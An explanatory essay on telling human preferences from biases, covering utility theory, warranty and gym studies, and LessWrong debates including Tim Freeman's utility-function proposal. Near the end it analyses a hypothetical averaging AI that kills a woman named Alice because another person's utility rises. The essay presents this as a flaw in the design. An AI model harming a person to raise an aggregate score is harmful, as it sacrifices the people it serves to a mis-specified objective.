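# Separating human preferences from biases with a utility function

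## Preferences, biases and utility functions

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another that guides a person's choices. A bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from some standard. Economists, psychologists and moral philosophers all need to tell the two apart in order to respect what people want without going along with their mistakes. This is difficult because people reveal both through what they choose or feel inclined to choose.

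Suppose a shop sells a washing machine for $400 and, for another $60, an extended warranty that replaces it if it breaks after the manufacturer's guarantee runs out. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the buyer pays $60 to avoid an average loss of $20. She may know the odds and simply dislike risk, or like not having to think about the machine again, in which case she is paying the extra $40 for something she wants. Or she may believe that one machine in five breaks down, which would make the average loss $80 and the warranty a bargain. Someone who sees only the purchase can't tell whether it reflects her preferences or a mistaken belief about the odds.

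Abito and Salant (2018), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, tried to separate these explanations with panel and experimental data. They concluded that the strong demand for warranties comes from buyers' distorted beliefs about how often products fail, rather than from ordinary risk aversion (a willingness to pay more than the average loss to avoid a gamble). People were willing to pay significantly less once they learned the failure probabilities, as one would expect if they had been making an error. *How do people value extended warranties?* reports two field surveys in which consumers greatly overestimated both the likelihood and the cost of a breakdown, but these mistakes alone did not explain their willingness to buy. The best predictor of a purchase was the peace of mind people expected from the warranty.

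Wanting the peace of mind that a warranty brings seems like a taste, but part of that desire may rest on an exaggerated fear of breakdowns and would disappear once the buyer knew the odds. It is therefore unclear whether someone who wants to respect her values should sell her the warranty or talk her out of it. The general problem is to tell which of a person's choices and inclinations express their values and which are errors.

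### Preferences, beliefs and intuitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They belong to someone and rank one thing against another, so merely liking strawberries is not a preference. Economists usually use the word more broadly than ordinary speakers do. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman gives the example of Bonnie, who would enjoy an evening with her friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. Most people would say that Bonnie preferred to go out but kept her promise. An economist would say that she preferred to stay home, because her ranking includes the promise and everything else she considers relevant. Hausman calls preferences in this sense total comparative evaluations, and defends the definition against several critics in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*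 (2024). The definition is convenient for predicting choices, but it means that a preference may already include obligations, fears and mistakes about what matters. Establishing that someone has a preference therefore doesn't settle whether it deserves respect.

Choices come from preferences and from beliefs about how things are, which can be true or false. In Hausman's illustration, Romeo takes poison because he falsely believes that Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, which he wanted far more, so his choice does not show that he preferred death.

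Even tastes can depend on beliefs. Margaret prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee ice cream and thinks only flavour is relevant, until she reads that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of E. coli. Hausman allows us to say either that her preference changed or that she had been wrong about what she was choosing between. On either description, her choice of flavour was open to criticism.

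An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Moral intuitions can be very firm. *What is Metaethics?*, a 2011 post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a finding from moral psychology that people tend to keep insisting something is wrong even in a hypothetical case where they admit they can give no reason. Such an intuition might express a preference, a belief or a mixture of the two, and the person who has it often cannot tell which.

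A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort, such as "always insure expensive things". Heuristics can produce biases, but using one is not in itself a mistake. Hausman cites the economist Herbert Simon's argument that heuristics may be rational for people with limited information and limited ability to process it, even though they sometimes lead people to choose an option that turns out to be worse.

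### Three standards for calling something a bias

In his 2022 book, the philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Kishore's 2024 review, *Thomas Kelly. Bias*). A shopper who guesses breakdown rates too high as often as too low is inaccurate but not biased, because the errors are not systematic.

Some philosophers think the definition is too broad. A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a person who keeps making the same mistake in logic is wrong without being biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against Kelly's view that the word has a neutral sense as well as a reproachful one. The objection about logic seems right as a point about ordinary English. But it doesn't undermine the useful part of Kelly's account, which is that calling something biased requires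 a standard, and whoever does so should say which one. Three standards come up constantly in arguments about preferences.

One standard is truth. It applies directly to beliefs, so a buyer who regularly makes mistakes like putting a 5 per cent risk at 20 per cent fails it. It applies to a preference only through the beliefs behind it. Romeo was wrong to believe that Juliet was dead, for example, but there was nothing false in his wanting to be with her.

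Another standard is the axioms of rational choice, which are formal conditions on how a person's preferences fit together. Hausman imagines Peter, who prefers a side of mouse droppings to carrots. Economists' model of rational choice allows that preference by itself. Peter is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. A person can easily meet this standard while acting on a false belief. The buyer who wrongly believes that one machine in five fails, and pays for a warranty accordingly, may be perfectly consistent.

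The last standard is the person's own goals. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test for small children called Less Is More. A child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and gets the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. They have no false belief about the trays and presumably want more treats, so pointing at the five works against their own goal.

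*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 per expected visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. If a member's goal was cheap exercise, choosing the flat fee was a mistake. But she might have chosen it on purpose, because making each further visit free removes one excuse for staying home. Whether she made a mistake therefore depends on which goal we assume she had, and her goal is what we are trying to infer.

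### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Around the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and that social scientists should make do with the order in which people rank things.

Hausman explains the modern idea of utility with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down all her options, with preferred ones on higher lines and ties on the same line. She numbers the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. Any such numbering is an ordinal utility function. A banana has more utility than an apple because Jill prefers it, so its higher utility is not her reason for choosing it.

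The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why ordinal utilities are no use for comparing gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so it represents the same preferences among them, but the second gamble now ranks higher because its average rises to 5.

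Choice under risk therefore requires cardinal utilities, which are numbers where the size of the differences is meaningful. Researchers can measure them by asking people which gambles they prefer. Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944.

In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok equals the lottery's expected utility, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. If she were instead indifferent when the chance was 1/10, Bangkok would be only slightly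 better for her than Amsterdam.

These numbers have consequences for choices she has not yet made. Consider two new lotteries:

| Lottery | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 |
| 90% chance of Cardiff, 10% chance of Amsterdam | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

If she maximises expected utility, she will accept the 10 per cent risk of Amsterdam, because that lottery has a slightly higher expected utility. But she might well refuse, because the other lottery carries no risk of Amsterdam. In that case no single utility function fits all her answers, and the arithmetic does not show which answer is mistaken.

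### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

So far the example simply assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what that assumption amounts to. It is equivalent to four conditions on her preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view at all is a violation.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
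- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then she likes a lottery between B and any third option C at least as much as a lottery between A and C with the same odds. What the two lotteries share makes no difference.

Another, more technical assumption is that she is indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries and a simple lottery with the same overall odds. Hausman points out that this excludes a taste for gambling itself.

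Continuity is harder to accept when one of the outcomes is terrible. It implies that a sane person would accept some small enough chance of death for $10, which many people deny. But according to the encyclopedia, anyone who crosses a road to retrieve a dropped $10 bill has already accepted a tiny chance of being killed by a car.

The theorem is that a person's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. A utility function represents her preferences if she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A lottery that yields outcomes O₁, O₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … has expected utility p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + ….

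The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u fits, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. The two lotteries in the table then come to 4.5 and 4.6, in the same order as before. The numbers therefore cannot be used for comparisons between people. Two travellers could give identical answers even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

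Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences which satisfy the axioms have a utility function. They did not show that anyone's preferences do satisfy the axioms, or that anyone's should. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* lays out the usual case for expected utility in three stages: impose the axioms, argue that they express requirements of rationality, then prove that whoever satisfies them evaluates acts as if she were maximising expected utility. The proof covers only the last stage, and it does not imply that she calculates anything.

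The axioms describe people poorly. Sotala cites experimental findings that humans violate them and so lack consistent utility functions, and Hausman reports that few economists regard even completeness and transitivity as universal truths. Whether people ought to satisfy the axioms is a separate question. One argument that they should is that someone with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left them where they started. Some axioms are less plausible than others as requirements of rationality. For instance, the encyclopedia questions whether everyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

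Buying the washing machine warranty cannot by itself violate the axioms. However small the risk, there is some utility function on which losing $400 is bad enough to justify paying $60 to avoid it. Inconsistency can show up only when one compares the purchase with the buyer's other choices.

### Applied ethics, normative ethics and metaethics

Whether anyone should respect a person's preferences, consistent or not, is a question for ethics, which many philosophers divide into three fields. Applied ethics deals with particular kinds of case, such as euthanasia or lying. Normative ethics is the search for the principles that should settle such cases, perhaps the greatest good for the greatest number or a list of unbreakable rules. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know.

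A shop assistant deciding whether to tell a customer the real breakdown rate faces a problem in applied ethics. The principle that honesty always comes first belongs to normative ethics, and the question of what makes that principle true, if anything does, belongs to metaethics. Questions in one field can affect the others. According to one proposal, valid preferences are those that derive from a consistent utility function, and the rest are bias. On that view, the assistant would need to know whether the customer's wish for a warranty derives from such a function.

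## Why the boundary is hard to draw

In 2010 Phil Goetz, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, argued on the site that nobody can separate preferences from biases by describing what someone values and counting as a bias whatever she does that serves those values badly. He also argued that only humans can have human values. He was answering people who hoped to build artificial intelligence with human values and therefore needed a description of them. But his argument is about what a value is, so it also applies to anyone else who tries to work out what people value, such as an economist or a shop assistant.

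### Values and the procedures that act on them

Goetz blames geometry for the common view that a person's values are separate from her reasoning. In geometry, the axioms are separate from the methods of proof, so a mathematician can adopt a better method and keep the same axioms. If minds worked that way, a person's values would be her axioms, and we could correct her reasoning without changing them.

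His first premise is that brains do not keep values separate from the procedures that act on them. His example is a moth that steers by holding the moon at a constant angle (a disputed theory, as he acknowledges). The moon is so far away that its direction hardly changes as the moth flies, which keeps the moth on a straight course. A lamp is close, so the moth must keep turning to hold the angle and ends up circling. We could say that the moth believes the lamp is the moon, that it likes flying round lamps, or that it has no beliefs or likes and only follows a steering rule. Nothing in its brain favours one of these descriptions over the others.

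Goetz finds the same ambiguity in a child who pulls her hand away from something hot. She may dislike burns and believe that hot things cause them, or she may simply dislike touching hot things. She may not even have decided to move, since a spinal reflex can pull the hand back without involving the cortex.

Goetz's premise seems right about moths, but we can tell people things, and this often helps to separate their beliefs from their preferences. Abito and Salant's subjects would pay less for a warranty once they knew the odds, so part of their demand must have come from a belief. Even if the brain has no clear boundary between the two, people may still respond differently to a correction than to an appeal to their tastes. The premise does show that we shouldn't expect this to work every time, since some habits, like the reflex, may not depend on any belief that we could correct.

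### When a bias carries out a preference

The second premise concerns the word "bias", which Goetz uses to mean a way of reasoning whose results disagree with some logic. Our ways of reasoning evolved because they produced advantageous behaviour in a particular environment, whether or not they were logical, so a departure from logic does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

Suppose someone interviews Fred about his preferences and writes a utility function from his answers. Fred then makes choices in various situations, and he keeps falling short of the best result according to that function, always in the same direction. For instance, he says he wants to save as much as possible for retirement, but he buys his friends a round of drinks every Friday. He may be biased, or he may care about his friends in a way he didn't think to mention, in which case the mistake is in the utility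 function.

So someone who consistently deviates from their stated goals may be acting on a preference. That much is hard to deny. Goetz goes further and holds that the only preferences anyone can identify unambiguously are those people act on. If we relied on those alone, we would have to say that the three-year-olds in Sotala's example prefer fewer treats, because they point at the larger tray and so get the smaller one.

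Goetz also tells an "allegedly true" story from an audio lecture. A psychology professor who taught conditioning used to pace in front of his class. The students agreed to lean forward and look interested whenever he moved to the left, and to look bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner. When they asked him why, he was surprised, because he hadn't noticed the change.

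No belief about the corner explains why the professor stood there, but doing so got him his students' attention, which he presumably wanted. Goetz offers three descriptions: a bias towards the left side of the room, a preference for attentive students, and a preference that turned into a bias when he kept standing there the next semester. Goetz says there is no right answer, but the last description seems better than the first because it explains how the habit began and why it would be pointless in front of a new class. If the professor gradually went back to pacing once standing in the corner no longer got him attention, that would be further evidence that he had wanted attention all along.

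Goetz concedes that most biases in the psychological literature are easier to classify, since they distort judgement in the same direction across many subjects and have little to do with what anyone values. But he thinks psychologists have deliberately looked for that kind. His counterexample is impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how long an event will affect one's happiness. Lottery winners, for example, are very happy only for a while. Goetz thinks this is because happiness depends on how fast one's life is improving rather than on how good it is. Someone who foresaw this accurately might not bother to pursue a lasting improvement, because the happiness would soon fade. Overestimating how long the happiness will last gets her to pursue the improvement anyway.

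That explanation is a conjecture. If it is correct, she may be doing well by the standard of her own goals, even though her forecast is false and she is therefore biased by the standard of truth. We can accept both judgements without deciding which one describes the "real" bias.

The moth's rule worked only because the moon used to be the brightest light in the night sky. Goetz concludes that a value consists of knowledge, procedures and an environment together, and that changing any of them gives a different value. Taken literally, this is too strong, since people would then acquire new values whenever they moved house. He ends with the more plausible claim that the more a mind and its surroundings differ from ours, the more value systems would be consistent with human values. He thinks more observations would not narrow them down, because we want to know how a person's values would apply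 if she reasoned differently or lived elsewhere, and her present behaviour doesn't contain that information. Formal work on inferring goals from behaviour has since made a related point precise.

### Evolved function against felt desire

Goetz considers two rules that might still draw the boundary. One is to follow a trait's evolved function, which is whatever effect helped it spread among our ancestors. The other is to follow what the person actually wants and enjoys. He calls these the evolutionary and the organismal preference.

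Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, so siding with a desire's evolved function over what people want implies that a couple using a condom is making a mistake. Few people believe that. Goetz mentions Catholics as an exception, because they take the purpose of sex to express God's will. By the same rule, anyone who stays childless to have more time for painting is making a mistake, however happy she is with the decision.

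Treating felt desire as decisive gives the more popular answer about contraception, but it is harder to defend for food. A taste for sugar, fat and salt once helped people eat well but now contributes to illness. If felt desire is decisive, this taste is a genuine preference and there is nothing to correct. It is also unclear which felt desire should count, because tastes can change. According to Harvard Health's *Controlling what — and how much — we eat*, people who keep to a low-sodium diet for several months come to prefer less salt, and there is weaker evidence of similar changes for sugar and fat. Someone may therefore want salty food today while knowing that she could want something else by next year.

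Fear of snakes is an even harder case. Suppose the shape and movement of a snake set off the fear, which evolved because some snakes are poisonous. Goetz asks us to imagine a world full of friendly mechanical snakes. If felt desire determines what we value, our aversion to them is a human value worth preserving. Most people would say instead that the fear had become a mistake.

Violence is also hard to classify. Goetz claims that men naturally enjoy it and that it takes a lot of social conditioning to stop them. If we define values by felt desire, this enjoyment is a value like any other. If we define them by function, we can call it an outdated way of protecting the tribe, but violence has served its function very well in some times and places, so we would have no grounds to object to a profitable raid on a neighbouring group.

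People seem to switch between the rules depending on which result they like. Goetz illustrates this with altruism. Under strict monogamy, siblings are as closely related to one another as parents are to their children, which favours the evolution of altruism within families. Suppose the descendants of such families are unusually kind to unrelated strangers. Judged by the evolutionary function of altruism, their kindness is an error, but hardly anyone would want to correct it.

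Goetz infers that our verdicts about which values are genuine come from the values we already hold, so relying on those verdicts is circular. Other societies would have given different ones. In the *Iliad*, Hector hopes that his son will kill a man, bring home the bloodstained spoils, and make his mother happy. The example shows that a confident verdict can be wrong, but not that all verdicts are equally good.

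### Punishment without prevention

In the 2011 discussion that produced the utility-function proposal, an objector quoted two more of Goetz's examples, from a later post called *Human errors, human values* (2011). The first is that people want to punish criminals even when there is a cheaper and painless way to prevent crime. This desire may have evolved because it reduced crime, and most of Goetz's readers had agreed that it is an error once we know this and have a better method. The second is sexual desire, which evolved because it led to reproduction. There are more efficient ways to have children, so by the same reasoning the desire for sex would be an error that we ought to erase.

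In *Crime and punishment*, Goetz suggested that most people would be upset if a prisoner could go in on Friday and come out rehabilitated on Sunday. If prison were only for preventing further crimes, they should be delighted.

A commenter replied that people might have good reason to be upset by a weekend cure for criminals. Punishment deters only if people expect it before they commit a crime, so the system has to carry out the threat even against someone who will never offend again. The cure would reform the criminals who took it but would not deter anyone else. The commenter added that outrage can serve to deter crime even if the outraged person never thinks about deterrence, just as animals have offspring without planning to. Goetz accepted part of this and amended his post.

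The example therefore needs the stronger assumption that the alternative prevents crime by everyone, not just by the person on trial. *Legal Reparations* (2014) distinguishes between forcing someone to do something that happens to be painful, such as paying back what he stole, and hurting him on purpose. Only the latter is punishment, because the pain is part of the purpose. Suppose that a town has eliminated theft by painless means, and some residents still want the last thief to suffer. Their wish is an error if we judge it by its function, since it no longer reduces crime, but a preference if we go by what they feel they want. Retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, would deny that the wish is an error, because they never wanted punishment for the sake of reducing crime.

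Goetz's comparison shows that the wish to punish can't be dismissed merely because its function is obsolete, since the same reasoning would also dismiss sex with contraception. But punishment hurts the thief against his will, whereas a couple using a condom aren't hurting anyone. One can object to the residents' wish for that reason and still admit that they really have it.

### Real desires that lose

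Several commenters on Goetz's 2010 essay made a similar point. One, wuwei, had no trouble accepting the love of sugar and fat as a true human value. A person also values her health, which may matter more to her. Besides, she wants the taste of sugar, so a good artificial sweetener can satisfy her almost as well. Wuwei also thought Goetz had confused people's preferences with the "preferences" of their genes, which are only a metaphor.

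That last objection seems to rule out siding with function. Preferences guide choices, and reproductive success does not guide the choices of a couple using contraception. In a later exchange, Goetz defended the importance of function, saying that reproduction provides the feedback that shapes human behaviour, while the desires built on top of it keep changing. This may explain where desires come from, but it doesn't mean that anyone also wants to have as many descendants as possible.

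The cases against felt desire are also much weaker if real desires can be outweighed. We can say that some men enjoy fighting and that other people's safety matters more. Respecting a desire doesn't require sharing it either. When Goetz worried that an AI with human values would have to like sugar, Michael Vassar answered that the AI should only want humans to be able to enjoy sugar.

Goetz replied that he had said much the same, except that in his account a whole network of other values outweighs the desire. The weights are also hard to set. Suppose a man says that his health matters more to him than dessert, but he eats dessert every night. If we infer the weights from his behaviour, he values dessert more and has made no mistake. If we take them from what he says, he makes the same mistake every night. Fred's case raised the same problem. Calling both desires real lets us count both among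 his values, but we still have to decide how much each one counts.

Matt Simpson, another commenter, proposed drawing the boundary around the self. He identified with only some of the programs running in his brain. Pulling his hand off a hot stove happened to serve his values, while attacking or fleeing from anything that looked like a snake was a minor annoyance from some other program. Goetz answered that an impulse someone is ashamed of may turn out to be valuable in rare situations, and that the values left after removing such impulses would no longer be the ones humans have. Simpson granted that he didn't fully know his own preferences even after setting those impulses aside. People do make the distinction he proposed, as when a smoker says that the craving isn't what she wants. But it relies on her judgement about which impulses are hers, and that judgement could be mistaken. The usual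 remedy is to ask what she would say after more reflection.

### Evolutionary accounts of human values

Goetz used evolution to make the boundary look arbitrary, but other writers have used it to decide which values to keep. Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on a value by pointing to its evolutionary origin. If evolution would have given us a conviction whether or not it was true, our having it is poor evidence for it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, rank these among the best empirical arguments for changing our values.

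Arguments that discredit a value because it evolved can easily discredit too much. A post at Econlib (2014) calls it absurd to suspend judgement about every belief that would help our genes whether or not it was true. Nearly every moral philosophy holds that a happy life is better than death or suffering, and creatures that disagreed would not have survived long. If an evolved origin were enough to discredit a value, we would have to discard this one along with the fear of snakes. Anyone making such an argument therefore needs another reason for discarding one evolved value and keeping another.

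*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that evolution and culture shaped human values for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, and that these values often do harm in large technological societies. It concludes that AI developers should not simply add up people's preferences and build systems to satisfy them. The paper judges values by whether they help such societies flourish. This standard is reasonable, but it is a moral one, and we cannot derive it from the history of our species.

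*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) separates inherent values from acquired preferences. Its main example of something with only acquired preferences is current AI, which has no values of its own but can imitate human judgements very well because it has learned from human text and feedback. The distinction is less helpful for sorting one person's inclinations. Goetz mentions an experiment in which monkeys learned to fear snakes more easily than flowers. Laboratory monkeys without this training do not fear snakes, so the fear is acquired, but the readiness to acquire it is apparently inherited. Even a clean separation would not tell us which inclinations were errors, because an inherited inclination, such as a taste for too much sugar, can be an error, and an acquired one, such as a love of Bach, need not be.

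*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a more detailed proposal posted on LessWrong in late 2025, defines human values as the evolved adaptations that make people prefer some outcomes to others. These include a liking for flowers, mild weather and honesty. Some serve the interests of a person and her family, such as wanting all the money in the local bank, while others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to someone else. The proposal is descriptive and explicitly sets aside whether anyone ought to have these values.

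The definition is supposed to come with a theory of error. Humans evolved as hunter-gatherers, and some of their adaptations work badly in modern surroundings, which evolutionary psychologists call mismatch. But the author lists several possible responses to the craving for sugar and fat. We could respect the craving despite its harm, go by the tastes people would have if they had evolved for their present environment, compromise, or develop better weight-loss drugs. He admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't determine which response is right. For serious cases, he falls back on asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, an idea he takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

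One commenter objected that values taken from evolution were likely to be tribal. The author answered that in a world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as one tribe. That is probably good advice, but it corrects an evolved value by considering the consequences of acting on it.

The author also denies that our evolved moral intuitions amount to a utility function. These intuitions rank some outcomes clearly, with the extinction of humanity near the bottom, but leave many others unranked, so they violate the completeness axiom. Many utility functions fit our intuitions about extinction but differ on, for example, how much individual freedom a society should give up for cohesion.

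## The proposal that valid preferences come from a utility function

In 2011, people commenting on *What is Metaethics?* argued about whether morality is anything more than preference. One complained that equating the two gives no guidance about what anyone should prefer. Another understood why people change their beliefs, since false beliefs get in the way of what they want, but didn't see why anyone would want to change a preference.

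One commenter then tried a different approach. The commenter had been trying to apply Yudkowsky's writings on metaethics to concrete moral dilemmas and had run into Goetz's argument that the line between preferences and biases is arbitrary. The commenter asked how people can tell which of their intuitions are preferences and which are biases.

One respondent replied that valid preferences look as if they derive from a utility function over possible future world-states, and that uncertainty about the future should interact with this function "in the proper way". He added, "Biases are everything else." He was apparently Tim Freeman, who had published a design for an artificial intelligence in 2007, since he refers to himself as Tim and links to Freeman's website. His answer was two sentences long, and most of the detail comes from his replies to objections.

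### World-states and uncertainty

A world-state is a complete description of how things are at a time. If utility attaches only to future world-states, a choice is good or bad only because of its likely results. Someone who wants a promotion can easily express that as a ranking of futures. It is less clear how someone who wants to have earned the promotion could do the same, because that desire depends on how they got it.

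Freeman did not define the proper way to handle uncertainty, but he almost certainly meant maximising expected utility. In another LessWrong discussion, he valued an even chance of outcomes worth 0.05 and 1 at 0.525, and concluded it was better than a certain outcome worth 0.1.

One commenter suggested that the utility function itself should specify the proper way to combine values with probabilities, which need not be a sum of values weighted by probability. This amendment would remove most of the proposal's force. Expected utility theory can be used to show that someone's choices between gambles are inconsistent because the same few numbers have to account for all of them. If everyone may have her own rule for combining values with probabilities, hardly any pattern of choices will count as a mistake.

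### Beliefs, plans and changes of mind

When asked what made his utility function valid, Freeman answered that it was a description of him, which he didn't judge as valid or invalid. The test was whether it compressed observations of his behaviour better than other descriptions did. Compressing a record means replacing it with something shorter from which you can recover the original. "She prefers tea to coffee" is much shorter than a list of everything a woman has drunk at breakfast for ten years, and it loses nothing if she has had tea every time. Freeman thought evolutionary psychology could help people guess his preferences, but less reliably than watching him would, and it couldn't show that any of them were valid.

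Freeman admitted that an observer has to guess a person's preferences and beliefs at the same time. Someone who wants to go to the grocery store but is wrong about where it is will walk in the wrong direction, which is no evidence that they don't want to go. Freeman therefore proposed to separate out the beliefs first. "I want to go north" may mean that the person wants to go to the store and believes it is to the north. Wanting to go to the store may in turn mean that they want food and believe the store has some. Removing all the beliefs might leave the actual preference, such as a wish to eat something interesting today.

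Freeman gave no rule for where the unpacking should stop, and the answer isn't obvious. Another commenter argued that someone who likes coffee has a preference for the experience of drinking coffee, and that we shouldn't go on to say she really wants pleasure. If we did, most people would turn out to have very few preferences and an enormous number of plans for satisfying them.

Freeman's general rule was "If a preference changes, then it wasn't a preference." A commenter who had taken up scuba diving after a pay rise said their preferences had changed, because they now wanted to lose weight and had lost interest in certain foods. Freeman called the new diet a strategy for supporting the diving. He argued that if the effects of different foods magically changed, the diet would probably change too.

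This led someone to ask whether preferences last from birth to death. Freeman replied that we can define the word in whatever way is useful. Constant preferences usually give a simpler description of a person, but if observation contradicts them, we have to use different preferences at different times. For example, he wanted his mother's breast at about three months old and clarity about morality at about 44. He then narrowed the rule to changes that result from reasoning or reflection. Under the narrower rule, a child's taste for sweets can have been a preference even if it fades as she grows up, but a wish she gives up after thinking about it was never a preference.

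### Weakness of will

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's own better judgement. Freeman defined a preference as whatever drives a person's behaviour when she has no false beliefs, isn't planning poorly and isn't behaving purposelessly, as in a seizure. He classed akrasia as purposeless behaviour. He said that he acted on consistent preferences badly when he had little willpower and better when he had more, and that he wanted more willpower.

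But an evening of television, unlike a seizure, can be deliberately planned. Someone who ought to be studying may choose a programme carefully, make popcorn and turn off her phone so that nobody interrupts. We can call this purposeless only if we have already decided that television isn't what she wants.

Freeman acknowledged that if akrasia has no cure, it is hard to say in what sense he wants to do the worthwhile thing, and one might as well assume that he only talks about it because it sounds nice. But he added that he would certainly want a cure if there were one, and "Maybe that's the important preference." This is a better idea than comparing akrasia to a seizure, because wanting a cure can show up in behaviour. If the student pays for software that blocks her television on weeknights, that is evidence that she wants to study, though the evidence is weaker if she also looks for ways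 around the software.

The scuba diver thought the simplest account was that people have several utility functions, some of which would benefit from weakening others. Less akrasia would help the diver's pursuit of truth and happiness, and less guilt would help the urge to procrastinate. The reply was that these functions must still combine somehow, because a person ends up doing one thing and not another. That is true, but a combined function that predicts everything the student does will also predict that she watches television, so it again counts her akrasia as one of her preferences.

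### An AI that averages what people want

Freeman needed the distinction for his specification of a friendly AI, meaning one that can be trusted with great power over people. The AI was supposed to infer everyone's preferences and maximise a weighted average of them. If it mistook his akrasia for a preference, he said, he was "screwed". He added that the specification had many bugs and asked people not to build it.

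In *UCaRtMaAI paper*, Freeman (2007) explained to a mailing list the design he had called "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence". The AI would consider many explanations of people's beliefs and goals, and give each one a starting probability according to a formula that favours simple explanations. A reader asked how the AI would know what someone wanted when they said "please get an apple for me". Freeman answered that this would depend on the simplest explanations of that person's past behaviour, together with everyone else's.

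Averaging people's utilities requires a common scale, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not provide. Freeman proposed giving everyone's utility the same limits, such as 0 and 1023. He pointed out that people compare utilities all the time. For example, everyone would probably agree that his desire to be alive tomorrow is stronger than someone else's desire to eat dinner tomorrow.

An example Freeman gave on LessWrong shows how much can depend on what the AI counts as a preference. Alice is so fixated on cookies that, on a scale from 0 to 1, living without one is worth only 0.1 to her, while being dead is worth 0.05. Bob finds her irritating. When no one gets a cookie, his utility is 0.8 if she lives and 0.9 if she dies. The total is 0.9 if Alice lives and 0.95 if she dies, so an AI that maximizes the total kills her. Freeman was arguing that people who care too much about one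 thing lose out elsewhere. But if the fixation is a passing error and life without a cookie is really worth 0.8 to Alice, the total if she lives is 1.6, and the AI has killed her because it mistook a bias for a preference.

Freeman's original design had a safeguard that would have saved Alice. *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (Freeman, 2007) proposed giving harm to a person more weight than an equal benefit, perhaps ten times as much. Otherwise the AI would take money or even internal organs from one person whenever somebody else needed them slightly more. At ten times the weight, Alice's loss of 0.05 counts as 0.5 and outweighs Bob's gain of 0.1. The safeguard makes errors about preferences less dangerous, but it doesn't help the AI find them.

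In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, Peter (2007) reviewed the design on his investment blog and thought it came close to what we would need if we had unlimited computing power. But he saw no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utility functions from behaviour, though he said the source code, which he hadn't read, might contain one. The commenter who questioned Freeman about preferences and biases in 2011 was asking about much the same step.

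### Sorting one person's choices

Together, Freeman's comments amount to a procedure. The first step is to take everything a person chooses and correct any false beliefs behind the choices. The next is to trace each remaining wish back to whatever she wants it for, and to set aside anything she does without a purpose. The last is to look for a utility function over future world-states that accounts for the rest. Any choice that doesn't follow from that function is a bias.

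We can try this on the traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, by adding some invented facts about her.

| What she does | What the procedure finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders tea whenever she could have coffee at the same price | No false belief and no further aim | A valid preference for tea |
| Walks north to a station that is to the south | A false belief about where the station is | She wants to reach the station, and her route is a mistake |
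| Takes Thai lessons, but would stop if she couldn't go to Bangkok | A plan for enjoying the trip | No separate preference for learning Thai |
| Means to study Thai every evening, but watches television | Either akrasia or a liking for television | Unclear |
| Gives answers about lotteries that no single utility function fits | An inconsistency | At least one answer is a bias |

The first three results match what most people who knew her would say, and the procedure reaches them without any theory of what is good for her. It also handles Romeo correctly, since his wish to die disappears once we correct his belief about Juliet. It has trouble with the television because it relies on our knowing which actions have a purpose, and with the lotteries because it can reveal an inconsistency without identifying the mistake.

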